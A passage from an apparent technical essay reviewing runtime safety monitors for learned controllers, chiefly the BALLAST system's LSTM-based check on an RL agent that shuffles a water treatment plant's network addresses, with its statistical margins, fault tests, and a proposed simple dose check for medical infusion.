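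Such a proof is harder when the monitor has to look further ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that shields, a related type of monitor, can guarantee safety but have mostly worked in small environments with a finite number of states. If the rule for what counts as safe comes from a trained network, someone has to verify that network instead.

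*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that contains an LSTM. The system defends a water treatment plant's computer network by changing the addresses of the plant's controllers every few minutes, so that an attacker's map of the network goes out of date. Each change can delay control messages and disturb the pumps. An agent trained by trial and error proposes each change, and the LSTM forecasts how the plant would react over the next ten seconds. If the forecast comes too close to a limit, the monitor rejects the change and the controllers keep their old addresses.

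"Too close" depends on two margins. The first is the error that the LSTM exceeded in only 1% of its forecasts on held-out data. The second is a fixed reserve for the disturbance that the change itself may cause. For one tank, whose level has to stay between 500 and 800 mm, the margins are 11.4 mm and 30 mm, so the monitor accepts only forecasts between about 541 and 759 mm. It also rejects any forecast of a level that the pumps could not physically produce, since that is a sign that the LSTM is wrong.

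In 50 simulated 30-minute runs with the monitor, the plant never left its limits. This shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5.8% of runs would have a violation. There were 8 violations without the monitor, and 5 with an earlier system that has no model of the plant. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues then made the LSTM's model of the equipment inaccurate, as if pumps and valves had worn since training. A 10% loss of pump efficiency led to one violation in 50 runs, and a combination of faults led to five.

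They state that the margin "does not constitute a proof of safety", because nobody can bound an LSTM's errors in situations unlike its data. They rejected training the agent to respect the limits on average, because going outside them once can damage equipment. But their margin is also statistical, and the LSTM's error exceeds the first part of it in one forecast out of a hundred even under normal conditions.

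It is also unclear whether the monitor needs an LSTM. A change of addresses disturbs the plant for tens of milliseconds, while the water level takes minutes to move. A monitor that only checked whether the current level was near the middle of its range might work as well. An argument like the one for the tank could then replace the measured margin. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge they did not run this comparison.

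The fallback in their system is easy because keeping the old addresses does not harm the plant. It is harder in medicine because a pump cannot take back a dose, so the monitor has to act before the dose is given, which requires a model of the patient. It could check the condition that Sirman and colleagues proved for their antibiotic controller, that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak stays within the limit. This check takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison before each dose, and the monitor could reduce any dose that fails. That would protect a patient from an LSTM that nobody can verify, as long as the patient's constants are right.
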